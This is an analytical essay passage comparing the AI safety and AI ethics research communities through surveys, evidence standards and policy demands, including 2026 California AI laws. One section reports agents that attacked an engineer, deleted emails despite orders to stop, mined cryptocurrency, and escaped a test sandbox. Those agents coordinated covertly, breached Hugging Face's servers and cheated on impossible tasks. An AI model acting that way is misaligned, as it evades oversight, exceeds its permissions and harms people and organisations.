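Harm from present technology can have long-lasting effects. An AI agent that decides benefits claims uses present technology and causes a well-understood harm, but a state that loses the ability to decide claims by hand could feel the effects for decades. People who dismiss "long-term" work as speculative or "near-term" work as minor are therefore confusing how well a harm is understood with how long its effects last.

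In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh tries to join the groups' accounts of harm by distinguishing decisive from accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the familiar kind, in which an advanced system causes a sudden catastrophe. Accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms, such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity, lost trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. These harms weaken societies and make one another worse, until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes collapse.

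If accumulative risk is real, researchers on surveillance or labour study part of an existential risk, and they would count as AI risk experts even under the narrow boundary. But the idea is hard to test, since almost any social harm might contribute to a future collapse and nobody knows where the threshold lies. A researcher who knows one of the harms well also may not know how they all interact. An official who accepts the argument would need people who study how whole societies fail, and neither group has many.

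In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor challenge the safety chain more broadly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They use the term to describe current AI, to predict the foreseeable future and to prescribe how people should treat AI. They reject treating it as "akin to a separate species". They think that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not when laboratories develop it, so the ethics chain's third link matters most. They also doubt that anyone would give great power to a system with a badly wrong objective, because it would first have failed at smaller tasks.

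According to a daily.dev summary of a later guide by Narayanan and Kapoor, organisations take a long time to build AI into their work even when everyone can use it at once. The guide contrasts their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate AI research and may lose control of the result. Narayanan and Kapoor think a middle ground is hard to reach because the two sides make different causal assumptions.

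In the reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That might explain its readership, but it doesn't refute its argument. A better objection is that some of the claim's three parts could be true and others false. AI might be normal today but not in ten years, and a policy that suits it now could then be wrong. The argument about smaller tasks is also open to doubt, because a benefits agent would pass its early tests if its case notes satisfied the checkers.

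### Tools and agents in Field's survey

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) examined causal beliefs directly. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

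Their answers tended to fall into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. They also wanted advanced AI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected AI systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The table gives the average ratings by occupation.

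| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
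| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The occupations disagree least about self-preservation, which is part of the mechanism by which safety researchers think AI could cause harm. They disagree much more about whether people could still switch the system off. Many academics and engineers seem to accept that an advanced system might resist its operators, but expect the operators to be able to shut it down anyway.

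The column for safety researchers warrants caution because all its averages are consistent with a sample of seven people, and Field recruited most of them through the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. Of the respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. The link is real but often weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on, had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in that belief. The link may also run the other way, since worried people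 may read more about what worries them. During the survey, each respondent read a short passage about AI, in some cases by a prominent voice on its dangers, and their views barely changed. They would probably have changed more if unfamiliarity were the main cause, although a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

The survey had no separate group for ethics researchers, and neither cluster describes their typical account. They could call AI a tool and still deny that it is controllable, because a person whose benefits are stopped by an AI system cannot turn it off. A few respondents took this view in their written answers. One said the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another blamed slow structural harms, such as rising inequality.

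### How the boundary changes the consensus

The share of experts who accept a claim depends on who counts as an expert. In a hypothetical field of 60 safety researchers and 40 ethics researchers, if 90% of the safety researchers and 30% of the ethics researchers accept that people could lose control of advanced AI, then 66% of the field accepts it. If 40% of the safety researchers and 90% of the ethics researchers accept a claim about systems already in use, then 60% of the field accepts that claim. If only the safety researchers counted as experts, these shares would be 90% and 40%.

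| Invented claim | Safety researchers who accept it | Ethics researchers who accept it | Narrow boundary | Wide boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People could lose control of advanced AI | 54 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 90% | 66% |
| AI in use does serious harm that institutions fail to correct | 24 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 40% | 60% |

Under the narrow definition of "AI risk expert", the first claim looks like a consensus and the second is a minority view. Under the wide definition, both are majority views, though a large minority rejects the first. The results differ only because of who is counted, since nobody has changed their mind or produced new evidence.

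The combined figure depends on the sizes of the groups as much as on their opinions. With 120 ethics researchers instead of 40, support for the first claim would fall from 66% to 50%, because 36 of them would accept it, making the total 90 out of 180. Since 66% matches neither group's level of support, a government would learn more from the two separate figures, together with some idea of which group knows more about the claim.

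Opinion was divided across Field's whole sample, with 43% agreeing that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. The safety researchers alone came close to a consensus against that view, with an average score of 1.57, but there were only about seven of them.

### When shared belief decides membership

Defining a community narrowly, by its shared causal beliefs, can produce consensus more directly. If people must accept the safety community's account of how AI causes harm to count as members, everyone who rejects it is excluded and the remaining members are certain to agree. Citing their agreement as evidence that the account is true would be circular. The same would apply to an ethics community whose members must accept the ethics account.

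This objection applies when someone uses Haas's definition to decide whose opinions count and then cites the agreement among those opinions as evidence that they are right. It doesn't apply to Haas's own use of the idea, because he never offered a community's consensus as proof.

A government could avoid circular reasoning by choosing experts on criteria independent of the disputed belief, such as training, published methods or a record of accurate predictions, and only then asking what they think. Climate scientists' agreement that people are warming the planet carries weight because doubting it would not disqualify someone as a climatologist.

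Self-selection can cause a milder form of the same problem. People who think that losing control of AI is a fantasy seldom spend their careers studying it, and people who think that algorithms treat everyone fairly seldom submit papers to FAccT. Even a neutral test of knowledge may therefore favour people who believe in the harm being studied. If Field had admitted only people who knew the vocabulary of AI safety, the sample would have become somewhat more worried, whether learning the vocabulary makes people worry or worried people are more likely to learn it. The same reasoning applies to most specialised fields, including medicine, so it is a reason to check whether specialists' predictions came true, but not to ignore them.

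### Agents that broke out of their tests

In 2026, part of the chain of events that AI safety researchers worry about stopped being hypothetical. *Rogue AI is already here* (Krueger, 2026) lists three events from three weeks of that spring. An agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code, another deleted a Meta safety director's emails while she told it to stop, and a third diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Three anecdotes from an unknown number of agents cannot show how often such things happen, though Krueger calls them a pattern.

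A much larger case followed in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and entered the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*, investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used a covert message board and that 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had given some agents impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to cheat, including finding the answers on another company's server. The investigators, from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, had six days to investigate and limited records. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had reached outside networks during internal tests.

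Many commentators on AI safety saw these events as an example of how they believe AI causes harm. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* described an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what researchers intended. Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treated the breach as a documented sign of loss of control. The institute had run exercises on such an emergency at a leading AI laboratory in April and June 2025.

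On the ethics side, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thought this was the wrong explanation. In interview remarks published by the institute, she said OpenAI had sidelined "very basic engineering practices and accountability" that could have prevented the breach. In her view, talk of autonomy or intent lets the company escape blame while it advertises its models as unstoppable. Her argument follows the ethics group's causal chain, in which a company's incentives weaken accountability and the lack of accountability leads to harm.

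Others made parts of the same argument. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the phrase "going rogue" moved the blame from the company to the model. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, who has published at AIES, told PBS that one reason an agent can go "rogue" is its training to follow users' instructions, and that sentience is not a reason. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, an October essay, the journalist Higgins (2026) rejected the words "cheating" and "hacking" and said that OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents. These are individual opinions, and no survey has measured what ethics researchers as a group thought of the breach.

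Most of these criticisms are compatible with the safety chain. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column whose writer disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argued that AI companies are responsible for their models but do not fully control them. The breach seems to have required both highly capable agents and a poorly sealed test environment. Khlaaf's explanation is incomplete without the agents' behaviour, since a neglected sandbox causes harm only if an agent gets out of it.

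The breach weakens two of the ethics side's objections. Raji and colleagues could say in 2022 that fear of losing control presumed abilities that deployed systems often lacked, but these agents had the abilities needed to break into a network. Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on deployment also fits the case poorly, because the harm happened while OpenAI was still testing. They could reasonably answer that giving agents tools and leaving them to run inside the company is a kind of deployment, but then a regulator who watches only products on the market would miss the danger.

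The contrast between speculative and present harm has narrowed on three of Prunkl and Whittlestone's four distinctions. Loss of control now concerns existing systems, immediate effects and a documented event, like the harms that ethics researchers study. The contrast has narrowed much less on the fourth distinction, extremity. A break-in at a technology company is serious, but it is weak evidence that AI could end civilisation, and someone can accept all the investigators' findings and still put the probability of that near zero.

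One large breach also does not show how common such behaviour is. The Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July, nearly twice as many as in June, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). The observatory counts reports, so some of the rise may be due to the publicity that month.

In 2025, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, and three colleagues there argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risk to people rises as people give an agent more control. Another company's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers more than a year later.

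## Values and standards of evidence

Two groups that explained AI's harms the same way could still disagree about which harms matter most and what would prove them. Haas covers these points in his first and third conditions, principled beliefs and notions of validity. Researchers have studied both more closely in AI safety than in AI ethics. They have done so mainly through the work of Ahmed and colleagues, whose looser definition of an epistemic community required little beyond these two conditions.

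### The epistemic culture of AI safety

Ahmed and colleagues took the term "epistemic culture" from the sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), based on fieldwork in a molecular biology laboratory and a high-energy physics laboratory, she defined epistemic cultures as "cultures that create and warrant knowledge", meaning the instruments, habits and working relationships through which researchers in a field decide that they know something. When an experiment failed, the biologists tended to vary the procedure until it worked, while the physicists tried to understand what their detector had done. A field can have a strong epistemic culture without any policy aim, as particle physics does, so finding one in AI safety does not by itself meet Haas's definition.

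The study began in 2022, when its five researchers looked at who was doing AI safety work with grants from the FTX Future Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, had set up the fund to support effective altruist and longtermist causes. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that most of the people the researchers found had studied computing, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. Many had read the same few books, such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.

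Effective altruism also gave the community a way of choosing problems. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours ranked causes by importance, tractability and neglect, and it argued that many people worked on AI ethics while almost nobody worked on existential risk. Ahmed and colleagues describe four practices that kept the community going:

- Online community-building: career advisers steer students towards AI safety jobs, and members post research on web forums, where others quickly build on it without waiting for peer review.
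- Forecasting: members estimate when advanced AI will arrive and how likely it is to end in disaster.
- Research papers: members in companies, universities and non-profits publish technical work on making models safe.
- Prize competitions: funders pay people, including newcomers, to work on the community's questions.

The Future Fund estimated a 15% chance of extinction or a similar disaster from loss of control if artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) arrived by 2070. In one competition, it offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved this estimate down to 7% or up to 35%, and asked entrants to post their work, or a link to it, on one of three community forums. Sceptics could win as easily as pessimists, which counts against the idea that the community only wanted agreement. But the fund was also the judge, because a winning argument had to change its estimate.

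Ahmed and colleagues make a good case that these practices reinforce one another. However, they probably exaggerate the role of effective altruism, because they started with an effective altruist funder and so were bound to find people whom effective altruists fund. They also left out AI ethics, which has its own conferences, foundations and much-cited books, so it is unclear how far a self-reinforcing culture sets AI safety apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that there is little comparable research on AI ethics.

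The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Its editors told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they had collected papers about power that had been hard to publish elsewhere, and that the contributors reviewed one another's work. Reviewers elsewhere had called some of the papers too negative or too sweeping, which the editors took as pressure not to criticise the field. Either the reviewers or the editors could be right. Review among sympathetic authors is a milder version of what critics object to in AI safety.

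### Replies from the field, and its growth

Several people in AI safety accept that the field is insular but defend the reasons. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Peer review in machine learning is also flawed, since some reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. David Krueger, an AI professor, was more critical. When he asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual venues, they tended to say that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, or were too busy.

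In AI safety research, reputation partly takes the place of the formal review used in other fields. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a selective site for research on making AI act as people intend, newcomers have to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) responds to Ahmed and colleagues by proposing a code of conduct intended to replace some of this trust with checking. Researchers would have to share their materials publicly, document their methods and disclose the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Outsiders could then challenge a claim, although they would often still need access to a company's model to test it.

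The field has also grown since 2022. The Future Fund collapsed with Bankman-Fried's companies that year, but Ahmed said in 2024 that the community was bigger than ever. Applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia and the European Union set up or funded research. It also calculates that 2024 was a record year for new organisations. The funding claim seems to conflict with the blogger bradleclerc's estimate that a single foundation supplied about 60% of outside funding in 2024, unless the two differ in what they count, such as whether they include the budgets of government institutes.

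Politicians also took up the field's concerns. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, describe how a warning about extinction from AI reached a speech to the European Parliament, and how the European Commission later appointed the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair a working group on its code of practice. Researchers whom governments hire to test models do not necessarily share the values of the donors who funded the field's early years. The study by Ahmed and colleagues is therefore better evidence about how the community formed than about what its members believe in 2026.

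### Preventing catastrophe and doing justice

Longtermism gives the most ambitious reason for working on AI safety. It holds that future people matter as much as people alive now, and that there could be vastly more of them. Extinction would prevent all their lives, so even a small cut in its probability could outweigh almost any benefit to people today. Some philosophers deny that anyone is wronged by never being born. Critics can also object that the conclusion depends on multiplying an enormous number by an unknown probability.

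People can care about preventing catastrophe without being longtermists. A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone in the future. If the 1% is roughly right, someone who cares only about the present generation could think reducing that risk is worth a great deal of effort.

AI ethics and fairness researchers more often appeal to justice, which depends on who suffers a harm, who decided to risk it and what they owe to the people affected. On this view, a benefits system that wrongly cuts off poor claimants is not justified just because it saves other people more money than the claimants lose. Bo and colleagues describe the field as focused on fairness, transparency, privacy, sustainability and accountability, with particular attention to the experience of affected communities.

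Many people hold both values, but the two conflict when time or money is short. For example, a regulator might be able to afford only one investigation, either of a benefits system that has already cut off thousands of people or of a model that might help someone make a pathogen. Someone who compares expected harm would choose by estimating the size and likelihood of each harm. Someone who gives priority to justice might argue that the claimants have already been wronged and are owed a remedy, whatever the estimates are.

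### What members believe and what critics say they believe

Critics often treat everyone in AI safety as a longtermist. Émile Torres, who once worked on AI safety and now criticises it, told Hendrix that the field emerged directly from a group of futurist movements that includes effective altruism. This history is partly right, since Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky shaped the early field, but later members do not necessarily share the founders' views.

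Ahmed's interviews support a more careful description. She told Overthink that most of the people she interviewed were very earnest, and that not all of them identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism. In 2019, well before the study, people she knew from the Bay Area had worn effective altruist merchandise while telling her that they just liked the community. Even committed effective altruists may be less enthusiastic about longtermism than their critics assume. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that people active across more than ten of the movement's causes had "lukewarm views about longtermism" and considered existential risk less promising than some other causes. Not all of those respondents were AI safety researchers, who may well be more enthusiastic about both.

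Concern about AI catastrophe also extends far beyond effective altruism. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a poll of 1,001 American voters that July, 70% agreed with the statement, as did about 40% of the Harvard undergraduates who answered a student survey in 2024. The statement gives no reason for the priority, so it attracted both longtermists and people worried about their own lives. In Field's survey, mostly of NeurIPS authors, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 17% thought that safety work often wastes time.

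Ethics researchers face stereotypes too. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list the assumptions that ethics researchers detest utilitarian ethics and deny what AI can do. Ahmed points out that many people who study AI's effects on labour or politics do not describe their work as AI ethics. No survey has asked ethics researchers how they would weigh present injustice against a future catastrophe, so the claim that they care only about present injustice is as poorly supported as the claim that every safety researcher is a longtermist.

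### What counts as evidence

The two groups rely on different kinds of evidence, though neither has exclusive use of any of them.

| Evidence | More typical of | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Safety | Estimating the chance of events without precedent | Nobody can check long-range ones in time |
| Experiments on models | Safety | Testing what a model can do under controlled conditions | The model may behave differently in use |
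| Forum posts | Safety | Getting quick criticism of new ideas | Most readers share the writer's assumptions |
| Audits | Ethics | Measuring how a product treats different groups | The product may change soon afterwards |
| Fieldwork | Ethics | Explaining how a harm comes about in a particular place | It covers few people and takes a long time |
| Legal cases | Ethics | Establishing who was responsible | Many victims cannot afford to sue |
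| Testimony | Ethics | Revealing harms that nobody thought to measure | It is hard to know how typical a story is |

Much of this difference comes from the subject matter. An extinction would leave no survivors to interview, whereas investigators could establish without a forecast that Australia's Robodebt scheme charged people for money they did not owe. The Robodebt case combined several kinds of evidence that the ethics side uses, and any one alone would have left an important gap. Claimants described the false debts, a lawsuit led the government to concede that one such debt was unlawful, and a public inquiry questioned ministers and officials under oath.

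Outsiders are most suspicious of forecasts. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that AI Impacts had received money from effective altruist funders, and that some researchers thought this might have influenced its questions about extinction. Katja Grace replied that at least one survey ought to ask whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. The funding is a reason to read the questions closely, but it does not show that the answers are wrong. Varying the wording and comparing the results is a better test of bias, and Grace's team has done some of this.

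Researchers in each group also disagree about their own evidence. Transformer quotes a team of researchers who warned that work on "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, could repeat the mistakes of scientists who tried to teach apes language half a century ago. The team argued that worried researchers may read too much into a model's behaviour, particularly when the same small circle writes most of the papers. On the ethics side, *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), a FAccT paper, criticises the field for valuing quantified and technical work above other knowledge. An audit full of error rates can therefore be received differently from an interview with one worker, even at an ethics conference. The paper recommends technical work that states its own limits clearly.

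### Evidence from people

Bo and colleagues asked researchers how much they value human studies, meaning any research that collects data from people, including experiments and interviews. Their 93 respondents reported how often they did such studies, how useful they would find them, and what stopped them from doing more. They also rated methods for addressing four scenarios, including the erosion of people's skills, biased decisions and human extinction. Seventeen people also gave longer interviews.

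Respondents in every discipline valued human studies more than they conducted them. They also largely agreed across disciplines about how serious the scenarios were, and rated both biased decisions and human extinction as higher risks than the others. This is some evidence against a deep split in values, although the sample probably overrepresents people sympathetic to both fields.

The disciplines differed only slightly over method. Bo and colleagues compared ratings of human studies with ratings of methods such as automated benchmarks (standard tests of a model). For a serious, current harm, sociotechnical researchers rated human studies 0.74 points higher. This gap shrank by 0.33 if the harm lay in the future, 0.38 if it was less serious, and 0.32 if the respondent was a technical researcher. Combined, these estimates give a gap among technical researchers of 0.42 for a serious current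 harm and 0.09 for a serious future one such as extinction. Technical researchers therefore also preferred human studies for serious current harms like biased decisions, and the timing of the harm affected ratings about as much as the respondent's discipline.

The interviews suggest reasons for the remaining difference. One technical researcher thought that qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than numbers. Another worried that if she did human studies, colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research and take her less seriously as a theorist. Some of the doubts were sound. A governance researcher called existing trials of how people work with AI badly designed and poorly controlled, and several interviewees questioned whether such studies measure what they are meant to measure.

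Lack of time and money limited human studies in all the disciplines, so what researchers publish is a poor guide to what evidence they would accept. Respondents rated obstacles to such studies on a scale from 0 to 4, giving lack of time 2.6, lack of funding 2.3, and doubts about whether the studies are useful 1.2. One interviewee said a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had abandoned a $300,000 study of people using AI. Technical researchers were also less sure how to do human studies, but training could fix that more easily than it could resolve a disagreement about what counts as evidence.

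### Shared doubts about tests of AI

Technical researchers in the interviews criticised their own field's benchmarks. One described an obsession with a single score on an arbitrary scale, which everyone treats as the measure of a good system. Ethics researchers make the same complaint, and there is a similar overlap between the two groups in the literature.

Among the 163 AI ethics and safety papers that engaged with the other field or combined its concerns with their own, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the most common theme was that safety claims must be justified before they are trusted. It appeared in 53 of the 71 ethics papers (74.65%) and 70 of the 92 safety papers (76.09%). One ethics paper observed that many benchmarks do not clearly define what they claim to measure. One safety paper found that a method for reading a model's internal state might detect the word "not" in a sentence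 when researchers thought it was detecting truth. Both papers identify the same error, a test that measures something other than what it is supposed to measure.

The percentages overstate the agreement a little, because the theme's most common code covers evaluation and benchmarking in general and could include papers that recommend more testing as well as papers that doubt it. No independent reader checked the themes or the rest of this coding. Still, the groups differ by less than two percentage points on a question about validity, where one would look for a split under Haas's third condition.

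### How the gap compares with Haas's cases

The experts in Haas's cases formed epistemic communities despite their different methods. The strategists and scientists behind nuclear arms control, including physicists, economists and political scientists, relied on calculation, game theory and imagined wars. Their evidence was more like the forecasts and scenarios of AI safety than the evidence of a laboratory science. Research on the ozone layer combined laboratory chemistry, computer models and measurements of the air, and governments needed lawyers and economists to turn it into a treaty.

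By that standard, the gap in methods between the two AI groups is ordinary. It may even be narrower, because many people in both groups trained in machine learning and can check one another's experiments. But the ozone scientists had a measurement that people with different methods would all accept, which the AI groups often lack. In 1987 researchers flew aircraft into the thinned ozone over Antarctica and found that ozone fell sharply where a chlorine compound rose. Similar tests exist for some AI questions, such as whether a face classifier makes more errors on darker-skinned women or whether an agent can escape its sandbox, but not for the probability of a catastrophe this century.

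The gap in values is harder to classify. In Haas's example of whaling, the cetologists and environmentalists stayed apart partly because one side would let hunters kill whales that the other wanted to save. Preventing a catastrophe and compensating people wronged by a benefits system do not conflict in that way, since a government with enough money and staff could do both. The two AI groups' values are therefore closer than those of the cetologists and environmentalists, even though the AI groups would often spend a limited budget differently.

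## Policy aims with and without ethics researchers

Haas's fourth condition is a policy enterprise, or shared practical aim. Shared values are neither necessary nor sufficient for people to want the same law, since their views also depend on which laws they think would work. The two groups' policy aims therefore need a separate comparison, starting with what each has asked governments to do.

### What AI safety researchers ask for

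One of the fullest lists on the safety side is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), an article in *Science*. Four requests recur there and in similar documents:

- Capability thresholds: rules should tighten automatically once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Ability is hard to measure in advance, so lawmakers often use the amount of computing power that went into training as a substitute.
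- Pre-release testing: developers should have to show that a powerful model is acceptably safe before they release it.
- Limits on training: governments should be able to license the development of the most capable systems and halt it if worrying abilities appear.
- International agreements: at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed red lines for all countries. For example, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

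Some AI companies now ask for parts of this. *SB 813* (2026), a briefing for California's legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and was the first author of the 2016 safety agenda. He wants outside experts to test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wants regulators to be able to block models that fail. Anthropic would have to obey these rules, which may make his support more credible, but it could also afford to comply more easily than a smaller rival.

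### What AI ethics and fairness researchers ask for

No single document states the ethics side's demands, partly because the field includes lawyers, sociologists and computer scientists who work on different problems. Five requests are typical:

- Liability: companies should answer for what their products do, as Bender, Gebru and two colleagues argued in their reply to one of the open letters of 2023.
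- Discrimination law: organisations should test systems for unequal results and publish what they find. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House science office issued in 2022, made this one of its five principles.
- Worker protection: the AI Now Institute's 2019 report said that workers should have the right to contest exploitative AI, with help from unions.
- Data rights: people should be able to see and correct the data behind a decision about them, and to appeal to a human being.
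- Bans on particular uses: the same AI Now report wanted regulators to ban software that claims to read emotions from important decisions about people's lives.

*Against Predictive Optimization*, a 2023 FAccT paper by Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, provides evidence for the last request. The researchers examined 47 uses of software that predicts what a particular person will do, in fields such as criminal justice, welfare and employment. According to *SB 947* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's briefing on a workplace bill, they concluded that such tools often fall well short of their claimed benefits and that developers should have to show that the tools do no harm. Safety researchers want developers of powerful models to carry the same burden of proof.

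The two lists differ mainly in who would be regulated. Safety researchers want rules for the few companies that train the most capable models, applied before release. Ethics researchers want rules for every employer, bank and welfare office that uses AI, along with rights for the people affected. Liability is on both lists, since Bengio and colleagues wanted developers to be liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. Some individuals have supported both kinds of rule. In 2019 Bengio joined Gebru and others in an open letter urging Amazon to stop selling its face recognition software to the police.

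### The common ground and its limits

Both groups propose independent audits, incident reporting, transparency and whistleblower protection, but they agree more on each measure than on how it should be used.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, shows how the safety side uses incident reporting. Developers must report a critical incident within 15 days, or tell law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis. Critical incidents are mostly deaths, injuries and failures to control a model, and a hiring filter that rejected thousands of women would not count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection opened in 2020, is closer to what ethics researchers want because it lists wrongful arrests after face recognition errors as well as car crashes.

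On transparency, safety researchers mostly want developers to publish their safety plans and test results for experts and regulators. Ethics researchers also want people to get an explanation when software rejects their claim or job application. Whistleblower protection is perhaps the easiest aim for the two groups to share. SB 53 protects employees who report certain risks at companies that develop the most advanced models. Google employees called for stronger whistleblower laws in 2021, after Gebru lost her job in a dispute over a paper on language models.

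Audits have the widest support, but some ethics researchers doubt them. In a 2023 paper, *Algorithmic Accountability*, the AI Now Institute warned that audits could let the industry choose the measures it is judged by, and could take the place of stronger rules. An audit also presupposes that the system should be allowed to exist. Someone who thinks employers should never predict workers' behaviour has little use for an accurate report on how well the software does it.

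The table shows what "the experts" would appear to want under each boundary, and on the common ground alone.

| Question | Narrow boundary | Wide boundary | Common ground alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which systems need rules? | The most capable models | Those models, and any system that makes important decisions about people | No agreed answer |
| What should happen before release? | Tests for dangerous abilities | Those tests, and tests for discrimination | An independent audit, with its content left open |
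| What should governments prohibit? | Training beyond agreed limits | That, and uses such as emotion recognition at work | Nothing specific |
| What should companies report? | Loss of control, attacks and near misses | Those, and wrongful or discriminatory decisions | Serious incidents, once someone defines them |
| Whom should the law protect for speaking out? | Staff at AI developers | Staff at developers and at any organisation that uses AI | People who report serious risks |
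| What belongs in a treaty? | Limits on training, and ways to verify them | Those, and protection for workers and consumers across borders | Shared standards for audits and reports |

The second column describes something like a policy enterprise, because all its answers serve one aim, preventing a catastrophe. The third contains more demands, but members would make many of them separately. A government told only what the two groups agree on would learn which procedures experts favour, but not what those procedures are for. On this evidence, the two groups together do not yet have the single policy aim that Haas requires, though they agree on enough to support many of the same bills.

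### California's laws of September 2026

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026 and a law on automated firing decisions on 30 September. The auditing laws reflect aims both sides share, while the firing law meets a typical demand of the ethics side.

SB 813 creates standards for auditing AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), anyone selling these audits in California must register from 2029. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or take jobs where a financial interest would impair their judgement. The laws do not require companies to have an audit, but a company that has one may find it useful in court, because the July version of SB 813 made audits relevant but not conclusive evidence in lawsuits over harm from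 AI.

SB 947 forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer who relies mainly on such a system must have a person investigate independently, and cannot use the system's output if that person fails to corroborate it. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Closes Legislative Session With Significant AI And Privacy Developments* (2026). It still allows AI in firing decisions, so much will depend on whether the investigations are real. A busy manager could simply approve whatever the software recommends. Raji and Dobbe described the same failure in cars whose human drivers were supposed to be watching.

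The committee's two briefings list who supported and opposed SB 813 and SB 947 in the summer. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside organisation that promotes it.

| | SB 813 (auditing) | SB 947 (discipline and firing) |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI | California Federation of Labor Unions |
| Other supporters | Alliance for Secure AI, Omidyar Network, Oakland Privacy, Children Now, Eticas (an auditing firm), four academics and others | California Nurses Association, Electronic Frontier Foundation, TechEquity Action, teachers, firefighters and others |
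| Support if amended | Encode and the Secure AI Project | None listed |
| Opponents | TechNet and a Los Angeles-area business association | California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Uber, Lyft, hospitals, counties, school administrators and about forty others |
| Opposed unless amended | California Chamber of Commerce | Business Software Alliance and four others |

The two briefings name no supporters in common. Some groups may have backed both bills, since the briefing on SB 947 names only part of a larger coalition, but the main supporters were different. Safety organisations and people concerned with children and privacy promoted the audits, while unions promoted the limits on firing. The opponents overlapped much more. TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce objected to both bills, and the Business Software Alliance (2025) wrote to a Senate committee opposing an earlier version of AB 1405.

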